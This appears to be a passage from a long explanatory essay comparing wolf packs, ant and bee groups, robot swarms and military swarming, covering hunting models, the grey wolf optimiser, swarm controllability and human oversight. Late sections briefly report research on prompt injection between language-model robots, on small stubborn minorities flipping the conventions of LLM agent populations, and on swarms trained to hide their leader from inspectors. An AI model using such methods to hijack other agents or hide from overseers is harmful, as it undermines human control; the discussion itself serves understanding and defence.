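In 2014 the same group of researchers used the model to study pack size. A single ring has room for only a limited number of wolves. With a = 1.5 and d = 1.25, seven wolves form a stable ring with a radius of 1.97. For eight wolves the formula gives a radius of 2.07, but that ring is unstable, and any small disturbance splits it into an inner ring at 1.88 and an outer one at 2.24.

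The researchers think this disrupts the hunt because some positions become better than others. Wolves on the inner ring reach the meat first if the prey is nearly dead, and those on the outer ring are safer if it can still kick.

The safe distance shrinks as the prey tires, so a pack can start the hunt in one ring and split later. The largest pack that never splits depends on how close wolves will go to that kind of prey and how far apart they prefer to keep from one another. Escobedo and colleagues calculated this pack size for several combinations of the two distances.

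| Prey | Closest safe distance | Avoidance distance | Largest pack that keeps one ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elk | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Bison | 1.7 | 1.9 | 11 |
| Invented prey A | 1.51 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Invented prey B | 1.51 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Invented prey C | 1.51 | 2.0 | 7 |

Staying further from the prey makes the circle longer, so more wolves fit on it. Fewer fit if each wolf keeps more distance from the others. If dangerous prey makes wolves do both, it could suit a larger or a smaller pack.

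The model's pack sizes for elk and bison are close to what biologists have observed in Yellowstone, but this is weaker support for the model than it seems. Nobody had measured the distances on real hunts, so the researchers chose values that seemed reasonable. With two adjustable numbers for each kind of prey, a model can match one observed pack size quite easily. The researchers ask for real measurements. The choice function for ants had a similar weakness.

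### Hunters that learned their roles

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues let simulated predators learn their own rules, whereas a programmer wrote the rules in Muro's model. Up to three predators chased one prey inside a square for at most 30 seconds. Each predator had its own neural network, which learned by trial and error over a million rounds. A predator gained a point for a capture and lost one for leaving the square. It treated the other predators as part of its surroundings and could not send them messages or work out their intentions.

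Predators as fast as the prey almost always caught it, even when hunting alone, so they had little reason to cooperate. When the researchers gave predators only 80 per cent of the prey's acceleration, a lone predator rarely succeeded and extra hunters helped a great deal.

The researchers compared the groups' success rates with what they would expect if the hunters were only trying separately. If one hunter succeeds with probability H, at least one of n independent hunters succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − H)^n. The slow groups did much better than this, except for pairs in which only the predator that made the catch got the point.

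When every predator earned the point, the group divided the work. Most chased the prey while one took a different route or waited where it could block the escape. They usually kept these roles from one hunt to the next but could swap them. A short set of handwritten rules, based largely on which predator was closer to the prey and how far away the other predator was, produced similar behaviour.

Groups of three predators did about equally well whether or not they shared the reward, possibly because the edges of the square helped them trap the prey. The predators also beat prey that people steered with a joystick, and again did better in larger groups. But unlike wolves in a forest, the predators always knew every position and speed, never got tired, and hunted on a flat field with boundaries.

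Engineers use related methods to train drones to hunt targets together. *Multi-UAV Cooperative Hunting in Obstructed Environments via a Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* describes methods that use a central network to improve cooperation among the learners. A group that acts without a central controller may therefore still have learned its teamwork with help from a central network.

### Enough to explain a hunt, but perhaps not the wolves' way

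In one kind of model, identical wolves encircle prey by following the same two rules, and in the other, separately trained predators do so by settling into different roles. Both show that a group can surround its prey without a commander, signals or a plan, but they don't show that wolves hunt this way, because other rules could produce the same pattern, as with the glass prawns.

A wolf can end up in the same place by predicting where an elk will run or by backing away from its neighbours. Telling which it did would require the tracks of individual wolves in real hunts. Under the two rules, a wolf's position should depend only on where the prey and the other wolves are now. If experienced wolves moved early to places where elk usually break away, the rules would be incomplete.

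The model also does not focus on how the prey behaves, as Raymond Coppinger, one of its authors, notes in Hampshire College's *Professors' Paper Explores Dynamics of Wolf Pack Behavior*. A robot designer could still use the two rules if the robots can see one another and the target behaves roughly like the simulated prey.

### When more wolves stop helping

When wolves in Yellowstone hunted elk, each extra hunter raised the odds of a kill by about 44 per cent, up to four wolves, and success levelled off beyond that. *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk* (MacNulty, Smith and colleagues, 2012) bases this finding on 469 encounters between wolves and elk, involving 94 individually recognisable wolves, in a park whose open valleys let biologists watch the hunts. Group size here means the number of wolves taking part in each stage of the hunt, which could be fewer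 than the whole pack.

MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, repeated the analysis for bison, which are larger and more dangerous than elk. Success in capturing bison levelled off at about 11 wolves. A lone wolf attacking a single elk had a 0.14 probability of capturing it, compared with 0.01 for a single bison.

Neither threshold is exact. The plausible range was two to six wolves for elk and nine to 13 for bison. For bison, a straight line fitted the data nearly as well as a line that levelled off, so more than 13 wolves might do better still. A capture meant that wolves bit and held the animal. Elk almost always died once this happened, but bison often broke free, so killing a bison probably takes more wolves than capturing one.

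The formula for independent hunters gives a rough idea of how much the wolves help one another.

| Hunt | One wolf | If each wolf had an independent chance | Estimated from the effect of each extra wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wolves, elk | 14% | 45% | about 33% |
| Eleven wolves, bison | 1% | 10% | about 23% |

Four wolves do worse against an elk than four independent attempts would. One possible reason is that they all chase the same elk, and an elk strong enough to outrun one wolf may outrun the rest. Against a bison, 11 wolves do about twice as well as 11 independent attempts would, which suggests that together they can do something that a lone wolf cannot. The figures in the last column are approximate because the published effects average over several packs and the solo rates are rounded.

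### Wolves that hold back

Success with elk could level off as groups grow because wolves get in one another's way or because some stop trying. Crowding is a problem for robots, as it probably was for Krieger and Billeter's foragers. But crowded hunters should take longer to finish, and the MacNulty team found no sign that larger groups of wolves did. Success did not level off any sooner in groups with poor hunters either.

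The evidence better fitted the idea that wolves in larger groups were holding back. Once a group had more than four wolves, the odds that any particular wolf helped to seize the elk fell by about a third with each additional wolf. The odds that it joined the initial attack, which is much safer, fell by only about 12 per cent per wolf. Breeding wolves, which have pups to feed, held back less than the others. Tiredness does not seem to be the reason, because wolves that had already attacked or picked out an elk that day were more likely to do so again.

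The same reasoning could explain the bison result. If one wolf has a fair chance of bringing down an elk, a fourth or fifth companion can let the others take the risk and still eat. If one wolf has almost no chance alone, each companion's effort makes more difference and more often justifies the danger. In this account, cooperation depends on how hard the task is for one member, as it did for the slow predators in the simulations by Tsutsui and colleagues.

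There are two reasons for caution. First, for the final stage of an elk hunt, a model in which group size had no effect fitted almost as well as the one with a threshold at four. Second, a wolf that looks idle may be helping. *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning* cites simulations in which "lazy" chasers that more or less kept their positions helped the others trap the prey from two sides. An observer who scores only running and biting could mistake a wolf that is blocking an escape for one that is holding back. Still, if many of the idle wolves were blocking escapes, success should have kept rising as their number grew, and it did not.

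The breaking ring is a rival explanation in which no wolf has to hold back. But the model treats all wolves as identical, so it cannot explain why breeders behaved differently from nonbreeders. In the bison study, researchers also saw wolves in more than one ring, although the model predicts that dangerous prey should make a single ring more stable. Both effects could occur in the same hunt, but for now the case for holding back is stronger.

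Hunting success does not seem to determine pack size. Packs in northern Yellowstone, which hunted mainly elk, averaged 10 wolves, although success with elk levelled off at four wolves. The pack in Pelican Valley, which depended on bison in winter, averaged 10.6. In Canada's Wood Buffalo National Park, wolves also hunt mainly bison, but their packs average only 8.6. A family can be larger than the group size that hunts best because its members live together for other reasons, such as raising pups.

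If adding robots stops helping, an engineer should look for the cause before limiting the group to four. Robots that collide need more space or better routes, whereas learning agents that leave the work to others may need a different reward.

### The grey wolf optimiser

The best-known algorithm named after wolves is based on the view of the pack that Mech had rejected. *Grey Wolf Optimizer* (Mirjalili, Mirjalili and Lewis, 2014) describes a strict hierarchy in which "the alpha's decisions are dictated to the pack", a beta advises the alpha and an omega serves as scapegoat, though it also mentions that an alpha sometimes follows the others. It cites Muro's 2011 paper for the phases of the hunt, but the simulated wolves in that paper had no hierarchy.

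The algorithm looks for the numbers that give the best result, such as the dimensions of the cheapest beam that will carry a load. Each "wolf" is one candidate answer, and X is its position. In every round the program ranks all the answers found so far and calls the best three alpha, beta and delta. Every other wolf then moves according to these equations, where L stands for the position of one of the three leaders:

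D = |C × L − X|

Y = L − A × D

new X = (Y_alpha + Y_beta + Y_delta)/3

The wolf calculates one suggested position Y from each leader and moves to the average of the three. C is a random number between 0 and 2. A is a random number between −s and s, where s falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the search. Early on, the wolves can jump far beyond their leaders. By the end, A is zero, so each wolf moves to the average of the leaders' positions.

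Suppose the alpha, beta and delta are at 10, 12 and 14, another wolf is at 20, and C is 1 for all three leaders. If A is 0.5 for the alpha, −0.5 for the beta and 0 for the delta, the formula gives 10 − 5 = 5, 12 + 4 = 16 and 14. The wolf moves to their average, about 11.7.

Despite the names, the equations use the ranking only to separate the best three wolves from the rest. Those three leaders count equally in the average, so swapping the alpha and the delta would change nothing. There is no prey in the equations, so the wolves gather around the best answers found so far. Choosing the leaders requires comparing the whole group, and every wolf needs their positions, so the method is not decentralised in the way Muro's hunt is.

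### What critics found in the equations

Camacho Villalon, Stützle and Dorigo (2020) argue that the grey wolf optimiser is not new because it repeats ideas from particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995 with flocking birds in mind. Each particle moves under the influence of the best position it has found and the best the group has found. In the grey wolf optimiser, the group's three best positions guide each wolf instead. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) examined the components of six such algorithms in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* and called all six misleading.

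Dorigo helped to create ant colony optimisation, so he does not object to learning from animals. But the first ant algorithms used a formula fitted to the behaviour of real ants, while the wolf algorithm took only the names for its three best answers from the wolf hierarchy.

Another criticism is that the optimiser favours answers near zero. This happens because the program multiplies the leader's position by the number C before comparing it with the wolf's. If the wolves have all gathered at one point p, D equals |C − 1| times the size of p. Halfway through the search, when s is 1, the position each leader suggests is on average |p|/4 away from the wolf's current position. That distance is 25 units when p = 100 and a quarter of a unit when p = 1, while at p = 0 the wolf does not move. The wolves can therefore settle very precisely on an answer at zero but keep jumping about near an equally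 good answer elsewhere.

The effect depends on how someone writes the problem down. If the best temperature for a process is 0 °C, the wolves can close in on it easily if the program uses Celsius. In kelvins the same temperature is 273.15, and the wolves make much larger jumps around it. Many standard test problems have their best answer at zero, so good scores on them may partly reflect this bias. A fair test would move the best answer to a random place.

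In the optimiser's favour, Mirjalili and colleagues tested it on 29 functions and report results very competitive with particle swarm optimisation and other established methods. They also applied it to engineering designs, including a welded beam and a pressure vessel. They justify the search for new methods with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no such method is best for every problem. The theorem is a reason to keep several methods available, but it supports any new algorithm equally well and does not rebut the charge that this one repeats an older method.

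In 2026 the critics Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo went further, arguing in *Beyond metaphors* that designing algorithms by hand from metaphors is outdated and that the field should automate more of the work. Others have tried to fix the grey wolf optimizer instead. Akbari (2021) reports in *A greedy non-hierarchical grey wolf optimizer for real-world optimization* that ignoring the social hierarchy largely removes a defect of the original algorithm.

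## How a group without a leader can be steered or stopped

A few members that know the way can guide a whole shoal of fish or flying swarm of bees, even though most of the others can't tell which of their neighbours know it. These few are called an informed minority. They have a goal or knowledge that the others lack, and they shift the group by acting on it. In a wolf pack, by contrast, a young wolf can see which of its parents is at the front of the line.

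Couzin, Krause and colleagues, in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), used a simulation to show how this can happen without any signals. Each simulated animal follows rules much like those of Reynolds's boids (separation, alignment and cohesion), with separation taking priority. An informed animal follows the same rules but adds a direction of its own:

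new direction = social direction + ω × preferred direction

The animal's heading is the sum of two arrows of length one, one pointing where its neighbours draw it and the other where it prefers to go, with the second multiplied by ω. Suppose its neighbours draw it north and it wants to go east. It heads 27 degrees east of north when ω = 0.5, and 45 degrees when ω = 1. The animals around it then partly align with its new heading, so the turn spreads through the group.

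Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel with a given accuracy. One likely reason is that the other members have no preferred direction to give up. In groups of 50 with five informed members, a stronger preference (a larger ω) among the informed members made the group more accurate but also more likely to split.

Couzin and his co-workers also gave informed members conflicting goals. In groups of 100, five animals preferred one direction and five another. The group took the average when the two directions were close together and picked one at random when they were far apart. With six animals against five, it usually followed the six, although 89 members had no preference and none of the informed animals knew which side was larger. Someone who added two animals to the smaller side could therefore probably turn the whole group.

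### Robots among cockroaches

Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) tried this kind of steering on real cockroaches in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*. Cockroaches like to rest in the dark and in company, and they stay longer under a shelter when others are already there. The researchers built small robots that followed the same rule and wrapped them in paper carrying cockroach scent, so the insects treated them as companions. Each group spent three hours in an arena one metre across with two shelters.

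Groups of 16 cockroaches settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and in 16 of those 22 they chose the darker one. When researchers replaced four of the 16 insects with robots programmed to prefer the lighter shelter, the mixed groups chose it in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 27 per cent for cockroaches alone.

The robots made the unpopular choice more than twice as likely. In 39 per cent of trials, though, the cockroaches drew the robots into the dark, because the robots also responded to company. A robot that ignored the insects would have stayed with its own choice, perhaps alone.

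Steering the cockroaches also took a lot of preparation. Halloy and his co-workers had to identify the scent and rely on a model, based on measurements, of how long cockroaches rest. Developing the robots and running the experiments took about 600 three-hour trials.

### Three robots on a track

Control theory has a stricter test of steerability. *On the Leaders' Graphical Characterization for Controllability of Path Related Graphs* (2019) defines a group as controllable if an outside input can move it from any starting state to any other state in finite time.

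Take three robots in a row on a straight track. An operator drives one of them, at position u. The other two, at positions x and y, move towards each neighbour at a speed equal to their distance from it. If the operator drives the middle robot, each follower has only that robot as a neighbour:

dx/dt = u − x

dy/dt = u − y

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x − y)/dt = −(x − y)

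The operator's input u cancels out, so the gap between the followers shrinks at the same rate whatever the operator does, and followers that start together stay together.

Now let the operator drive a robot at the end of the row, with x next to it and y beyond x:

dx/dt = (u − x) + (y − x)

dy/dt = x − y

The second equation can be rewritten as x = y + dy/dt. A path for y therefore fixes the path of x as well, and putting both into the first equation gives the input that produces them:

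u = d²y/dt² + 3 dy/dt + y

The operator chooses a path for y with the right position and speed at the start and end, then drives according to this formula. Both followers can reach any positions the operator wants.

Suppose both followers start at 0 and the operator wants x at 1 and y at 0 one second later. The path y = t³ − t² achieves this with u = t³ + 8t² − 2, so the driven robot has to move from −2 to 7 to put its followers one unit apart. The followers don't stay there, because y immediately starts moving towards x. The operator can keep the gap open only by keeping the whole row moving, so a group can pass the test even if it can't hold the state it reaches.

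The middle position fails because the two followers are interchangeable. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) studied how the layout of a network affects control through leaders in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*. *Further analysis on structure and spectral properties of symmetric graphs* (2022) gives a test for larger groups with one driven member. The followers' rule can be written as a matrix, whose eigenvectors are patterns of displacement that shrink without changing shape. The group is controllable only if no eigenvector has displacements that add up to zero. When the driver is in the middle, moving one follower left and the other equally far right is an eigenvector whose displacements add up to zero.

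Large groups can be much harder to control in this sense. According to *Controllability and Fraction of Leaders in Infinite Network* (2014), if a one-way chain grows without limit, driving a fixed number of its members is not enough to control it, but driving a fixed fraction is. In a star, where one central member is followed by all the others, the operator has to drive the centre and all but one of the rest.

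This does not contradict the finding that larger groups need a smaller share of informed animals, because the tasks are different. An informed minority gives the whole group one direction, while full controllability means being able to place each member separately. Even the driver in the middle of the track can take both followers anywhere, provided they go together.

### When an operator should wait

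The operator on the track knows every position and the exact rule. People who supervise robot swarms usually know less, and their commands can interrupt a pattern that is still forming.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find coloured targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. After each command to change direction, every robot started with its own error in heading, then repeatedly averaged its heading with those of its neighbours. If a new command came before the averaging had finished, the errors returned.

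The participants worked under three conditions. In two of them, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took another 10 seconds to come back. In one of those two, the screen also showed where the robots would probably be when a command took effect.

| Condition | Commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
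| Delay with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

A higher connectivity score means the swarm is less likely to break up. The robots stayed better connected because the delay made people wait. Walker and his co-workers called the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence". But people found the fewest targets with a plain delay. With predicted positions, they found about as many as with no delay while giving a third fewer commands.

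A later command can sometimes bring a group to its goal sooner, and an example with one robot shows why. Suppose the robot's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance in metres from its goal, so that it slows down as it approaches, much as averaging robots do when they near agreement. It sets off for a point 10 metres away, but the operator then decides it should stop at 5 metres. If the operator sends the new goal at once, the robot takes 39 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If the operator waits until the robot passes the 5-metre mark, it gets there in 7 seconds because it moves faster while heading for the farther point, and the new command only has to keep it there.

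*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that, for a class of linear systems, waiting before giving a swarm a new command can improve the result, and gave a method for calculating the best moment to act. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), people came close to the best timing with practice, and displays that showed how closely the robots agreed could improve participants' performance.

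Robots sometimes do at least as well on their own as under human control. In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 people guide swarms of 50 to 200 robots, either by selecting groups of robots and giving them orders or by placing beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby. Like an ant trail, beacons act through the surroundings. Selecting robots generally worked better, especially in large swarms.

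In open terrain, simple swarms did better without an operator, but human operators adapted better to obstacles. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) likewise found, in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, that some human influence helped among obstacles and narrow passages, but that beyond a certain point more influence made the swarm perform worse.

An operator also has to work out what the group is doing from the movements of its many members. In *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2016), participants were good at recognising when robots were gathering, flocking or dispersing, even against background noise, and gathering was the easiest to spot. But an operator also needs to predict how a command will change the group's behaviour, which is harder than recognising a pattern that is already visible.

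### Putting leaders back

The most common way to steer a robot swarm is through one or a few leaders whose movements spread to the rest. Deka, Sycara and colleagues point out in *Human vs. Deep Neural Network Performance at a Leader Identification Task* that this makes the swarm vulnerable to "decapitation" again, because an enemy who finds the leader can remove it. Broadcasting orders to every robot avoids this problem and works faster, but it can weaken agreement among the robots and isolate some.

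One remedy is to hide the leader. A leader that turned too sharply would lose its followers, so it steers them with small deviations, which already make it harder to spot. Deka and colleagues trained simulated swarms to follow a leader to a goal and trained a neural network to identify the leader.

The network correctly identified the leader 86 per cent of the time, and human observers 60 per cent. After the researchers trained the swarm to deceive the network, the network's accuracy fell to 13 per cent and the observers' to 33 per cent. A swarm that hides its leader from an enemy therefore also hides it, to some extent, from an inspector trying to find out who directs it.

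Another remedy is to make the leader replaceable. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that build a temporary hierarchy. Every robot runs the same program and starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two groups meet, they can merge under a single brain. Robots pass what they sense up the hierarchy, one neighbour at a time, and instructions come back down the same way. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same goals.

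In one task, robots had to find the larger of two openings in a wall. Those that saw an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. Groups of up to 12 real robots, some flying and some on wheels, completed this and four other kinds of task.

In simulations, groups of up to 125 robots always formed the intended hierarchy in the time allowed, but groups of 220 to 250 robots failed to do so in about a fifth of trials.

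Zhu and colleagues write that leaderless swarms are difficult or impossible to design analytically, can take too long to decide, and have been slow to leave the laboratory. Their criticism carries more weight because one of them, Dorigo, helped to create ant colony optimisation. They concede that for many tasks it helps to have one member with an overall plan, but their solution keeps a feature of ant colonies they still consider useful: no particular member has to fill that role.

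### Testing "no head to cut off"

There is good evidence that a swarm can keep working after losing members. Zhu and colleagues gave each of 65 simulated robots a two-in-three chance of failing during a mission. In every trial, the robots that could still move reorganised and carried on, even when the robot acting as the brain had failed. Removing robots at random would not have stopped the group.

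But members are not always interchangeable. In the trials with real robots, losing a wheeled robot did little harm, but losing a flying one cut off some of the ground robots that depended on it. Losses can also leave a group running without its operator being able to steer it. If the middle robot on the track breaks down, the operator at one end can't influence the robot at the other. Jafari, Ajorlou and Aghdam, in *Leader localization in multi-agent systems subject to failure*, propose measures of how well control through leaders withstands the failure of agents and links.

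A member that keeps working but never changes its position can do more damage than one that disappears. If the driven robot at the end of the track jams at position 5, the equations have a steady state only when x and y are also 5, so the other two robots eventually end up there, however far away they began. If the robots at both ends jam, one at 0 and one at 10, the robot between them stops at 5 and the group never agrees on a position.

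The same happens in longer rows, but more slowly. The remaining distance to the jammed robot eventually halves about every 1.8 units of time with two followers and about every 31 with ten, so an operator has more time to notice the fault in a longer row.

The followers respond to a jammed robot just as they do to one that an operator is driving, so a fault or an intruder can steer the group in the same way. A designer could have each robot ignore whichever neighbour differs most from the rest. This would limit the harm from a single faulty robot, but the robots would also tend to ignore a single robot that an operator was using to turn the group.

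Language models add another risk. *LLM2Swarm* (2024), which describes robots that reason and communicate through language models, warns that there is no guarantee such a swarm will behave as intended. It calls for ways to identify robots that send misleading information, and for research on whether one robot could reprogram another by slipping instructions into the text its model reads (prompt injection). Unlike a jammed robot, which changes only where its neighbours go, a successful injection could change the rule they follow.

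### Stubborn members among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how many stubborn members it takes to move a group of language-model agents. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose a letter, Q or M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last few meetings but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. Populations settled on one letter without a central controller.

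The researchers then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and introduced agents that always used the other one. The table shows how many of these agents were needed to make the whole population switch. When they started without an agreed letter, populations of all four models settled on M more often than on the other letter.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
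| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

These results don't give a general threshold for protecting a group of agents or taking one over. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25 per cent, and the models' thresholds fall on both sides of that figure. The lowest threshold is also not fully comparable with the others, because the Llama 3 agents were in a larger population and remembered three meetings instead of five. All four models are old by the standards of 2026. The choice between two letters affected only the agents' points, and agents with a reason to prefer one option might be harder to persuade to switch.

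The zero in the table, which is at least as important as the 2 per cent, means that populations of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on Q switched to M without any stubborn members. Yet single agents with no memory showed no detectable preference, picking M 5,079 times out of 10,000.

The preference appeared only after agents had met others. Agents that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. Agents that had played Q and then M, and had also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45 per cent. Differences like this added up as the agents kept meeting, and all 40 populations that started from scratch settled on M.

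This works like a shared fault. Every agent had the same tendency, so removing any of them would not have helped. Testing each one alone before they interacted would not have revealed the tendency. Other shared faults disable a group instead of steering it. When Zhu and colleagues switched off vision or radio for all their simulated robots for 30 seconds, the groups recovered and left behind at most three of 65 robots. They could recover because the fault ended. A group could not recover from a lasting fault, such as the loss of the laptop that drew the light trails in the maze experiment.

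### Why steering does not provide oversight

The animal findings most relevant to steering a group are the informed minority, the cockroach robots and the false food signals that sent harvester ants out to forage. In each case, an outsider who controls a small part of the group, or of what it senses, can change what the whole group does. According to the bees' voting model, the same intervention will have less effect once the group has committed itself.

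Overseeing a group also requires being able to follow what it is doing and stop it. In the cockroach experiment, people could do this only because of the laboratory equipment and setting. A camera recorded the arena, software located each individual 25 times a second, and the researchers could end a trial whenever they liked. The cockroaches' own signals evolved to influence other cockroaches, and no animal group has had to answer to an outside supervisor.

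An informed minority can make oversight harder. Its members steer the group without identifying themselves, so an observer may see the group turn without knowing that a few members caused it or what their goal was. In simulations, informed animals tended to travel near the front, so a member's position may suggest that it is steering but doesn't prove it.

Designers therefore have to add oversight to the machines. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people who work with swarms in emergencies, argues that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, which depends on what that person can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can contest and override the swarm's actions, and how their organisation judges their decisions.

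In the 2012 experiment by Walker and colleagues, each robot switched off its own motors on a stop command, regardless of what its neighbours did. Ants and bees have no such feature. A command like this avoids the slow spread of influence from member to member, but it works only on robots that receive and obey it.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) points out that most research on steering swarms assumes people can program or contact the members. This isn't true of wild animals, so the paper turns to shepherding, in which a robot moves a group by the way it approaches. Someone facing a swarm of programs that a stranger controls may also be unable to order the programs to stop, but could still change what they encounter or cut off a service they all need.

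## Drone swarms and the military use of the comparison

Military writers took an interest in swarms before anyone had robots that could form one. *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 2000) proposed swarming as a doctrine for human soldiers. Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used the word to mean a coordinated attack from all directions by many small, scattered units that come together to strike, separate, and come together again.

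They drew on animals as well as history. Ants and bees overwhelm an opponent from every side, while wolves and hyenas cut one weak animal out of a herd. They compared bees to guided missiles, because a bee dies after stinging, and ants to troops, because ants can go on fighting. But they warned that military swarming "cannot be modeled closely after swarming in the animal kingdom".

Arquilla and Ronfeldt's definition of swarming describes the shape of an attack, not who directs it. One of their examples is the Battle of Britain in 1940, when the Royal Air Force detected German bombers by radar and sent word to scattered airfields, whose fighters converged on the attackers. Those fighters took orders from a headquarters, so they were not a swarm in the strict sense that applies to ants and bees. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also thought that swarming needed fast, reliable communications more than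 any other way of fighting did, whereas an ant on a trail needs only the scent on the ground.

A companion study, *Swarming on the Battlefield* (Edwards, 2000), compared ten historical cases. Successful swarms were usually hard to find or catch and knew more than their opponents about where everyone was. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali militiamen headed for the sound of gunfire and for two crashed American helicopters, a very simple rule for each man to follow. But they also had a radio network and probably a commander. Edwards chose the cases to cover different types of swarming, so they can't show how often it works.

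### What military writers expected from robots

By the 2010s the idea had moved from soldiers to machines. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, argued that cooperating robots could bring greater numbers, coordination, intelligence and speed to a battle. He was also worried about cost. Between 2001 and 2008 the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 per cent after inflation, but the number of ships fell by 10 per cent and the number of aircraft by 20 per cent. Large numbers of cheap robots might reverse that trend.

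One hope was to saturate a defence by sending more attackers at once than it can deal with. The attackers must be numerous and well timed, but they need not cooperate. Scharre (2015) writes in *Unleash the Swarm* that "a deluge is not a swarm". On one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine. Most drones of this kind fly to a location entered before launch, so the attack was a deluge in Scharre's sense.

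Another hope was that swarms would be resilient. Scharre (2015) writes in *Commanding the Swarm* that an enemy cannot cripple or hijack a whole swarm that has no central controller, although it could hijack parts of it. The animal evidence supports the claim about crippling better than the claim about hijacking. False food signals misled harvester ant colonies, and four robots could redirect a group of cockroaches, so an enemy who hijacked part of a swarm might be able to steer the rest.

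Military writers also hoped that commanders could state an aim and let the robots work out how to achieve it, without detailed orders. Scharre accepts that this makes the robots' specific actions harder to predict. But he overstates the ants' abilities when he writes that a colony converges on the best route to food. Argentine ants kept using a long branch after researchers added a shorter one, and a drone swarm with similar feedback could get stuck on a poor choice in the same way.

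In *Swarming*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2003) complained that some military circles saw swarming only as a speciality of autonomous systems, when the harder task was to reorganise the forces themselves.

### The submarine "wolf packs"

German submarines, or U-boats, hunted Allied convoys in groups during the Second World War, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt call them the best military example of a pack. But the U-boats depended on a headquarters hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, whereas real wolves can follow a parent they can see, and simulated wolves surround prey without any orders.

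The U.S. Naval Institute describes how Admiral Karl Dönitz ran the hunt.

1. His headquarters placed U-boats in a line across a likely shipping route. Each boat radioed its position daily, and headquarters moved the line as new intelligence arrived.
2. The first boat to sight a convoy followed it and kept reporting its position, course and speed.
3. Headquarters directed the other boats towards the convoy, and the following boat sent out a signal they could home in on.
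4. Once the pack had gathered, each captain attacked as he saw fit.

Dönitz therefore centrally controlled how the U-boats searched and gathered, but not how they attacked. Edwards explains that the Germans decided against putting a commander on the scene because escorts could force his boat deep under water, where he could not receive signals or send instructions.

The method worked very well at first. In October 1940 five U-boats got in among the 34 ships of a convoy from Canada and sank 22. But every report went out by radio, and the Allies could intercept it. In 1939 shore stations could locate a transmitter only to within about 50 miles, and Dönitz believed nobody could decipher enough messages in time to matter. The Allies later put direction finders on their escort ships and learned to read much of the coded traffic, which let them steer convoys away from the lines of waiting U-boats.

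In May 1943 the Allies sank 42 U-boats, and Dönitz temporarily withdrew the rest. The U-boats' use of radio was only part of the reason, since the Allies by then also had more escorts, better radar and aircraft that could cover the whole crossing. Still, much of the risk came from the way Dönitz commanded the boats by radio. Otto Kretschmer, one of the most successful captains, mostly kept radio silence.

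One drawback of the independent attacks was that they worked less well against large convoys than small ones. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) explain why in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*. If four small convoys merge and keep all their escorts, the ships cover four times the area of one small convoy, but the perimeter is only twice as long, so each kilometre of it has twice as many escorts. A lone U-boat is then half as likely to get through, and once inside it can sink no more ships than before.

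In a computer simulation, Lloyd and colleagues found that the U-boats would have sunk many more ships if each pack had stayed outside the convoy and fired together under one commander. They blame the failure to try this partly on Dönitz's style of command and partly on a Nazi culture that celebrated the individual ace. On this evidence, the packs had too much central direction while they gathered and too little coordination when they attacked, and neither problem is apparent from the name "wolf pack".

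### Four arrangements that people call a swarm

The word "swarm" now covers groups of drones that work in very different ways. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) warn in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that these groups can be hard to tell apart without knowing the algorithms. For most practical purposes, the important differences are who picks the target and what happens when radio links fail.

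| Arrangement | Who picks the target | When links fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-programmed formation | A person, before launch | Each drone follows its stored path, or lands if its program includes that step |
| Many drones under one ground station | A person or a planning program at the station | Drones receive no new tasks and do whatever their designers chose as a fallback |
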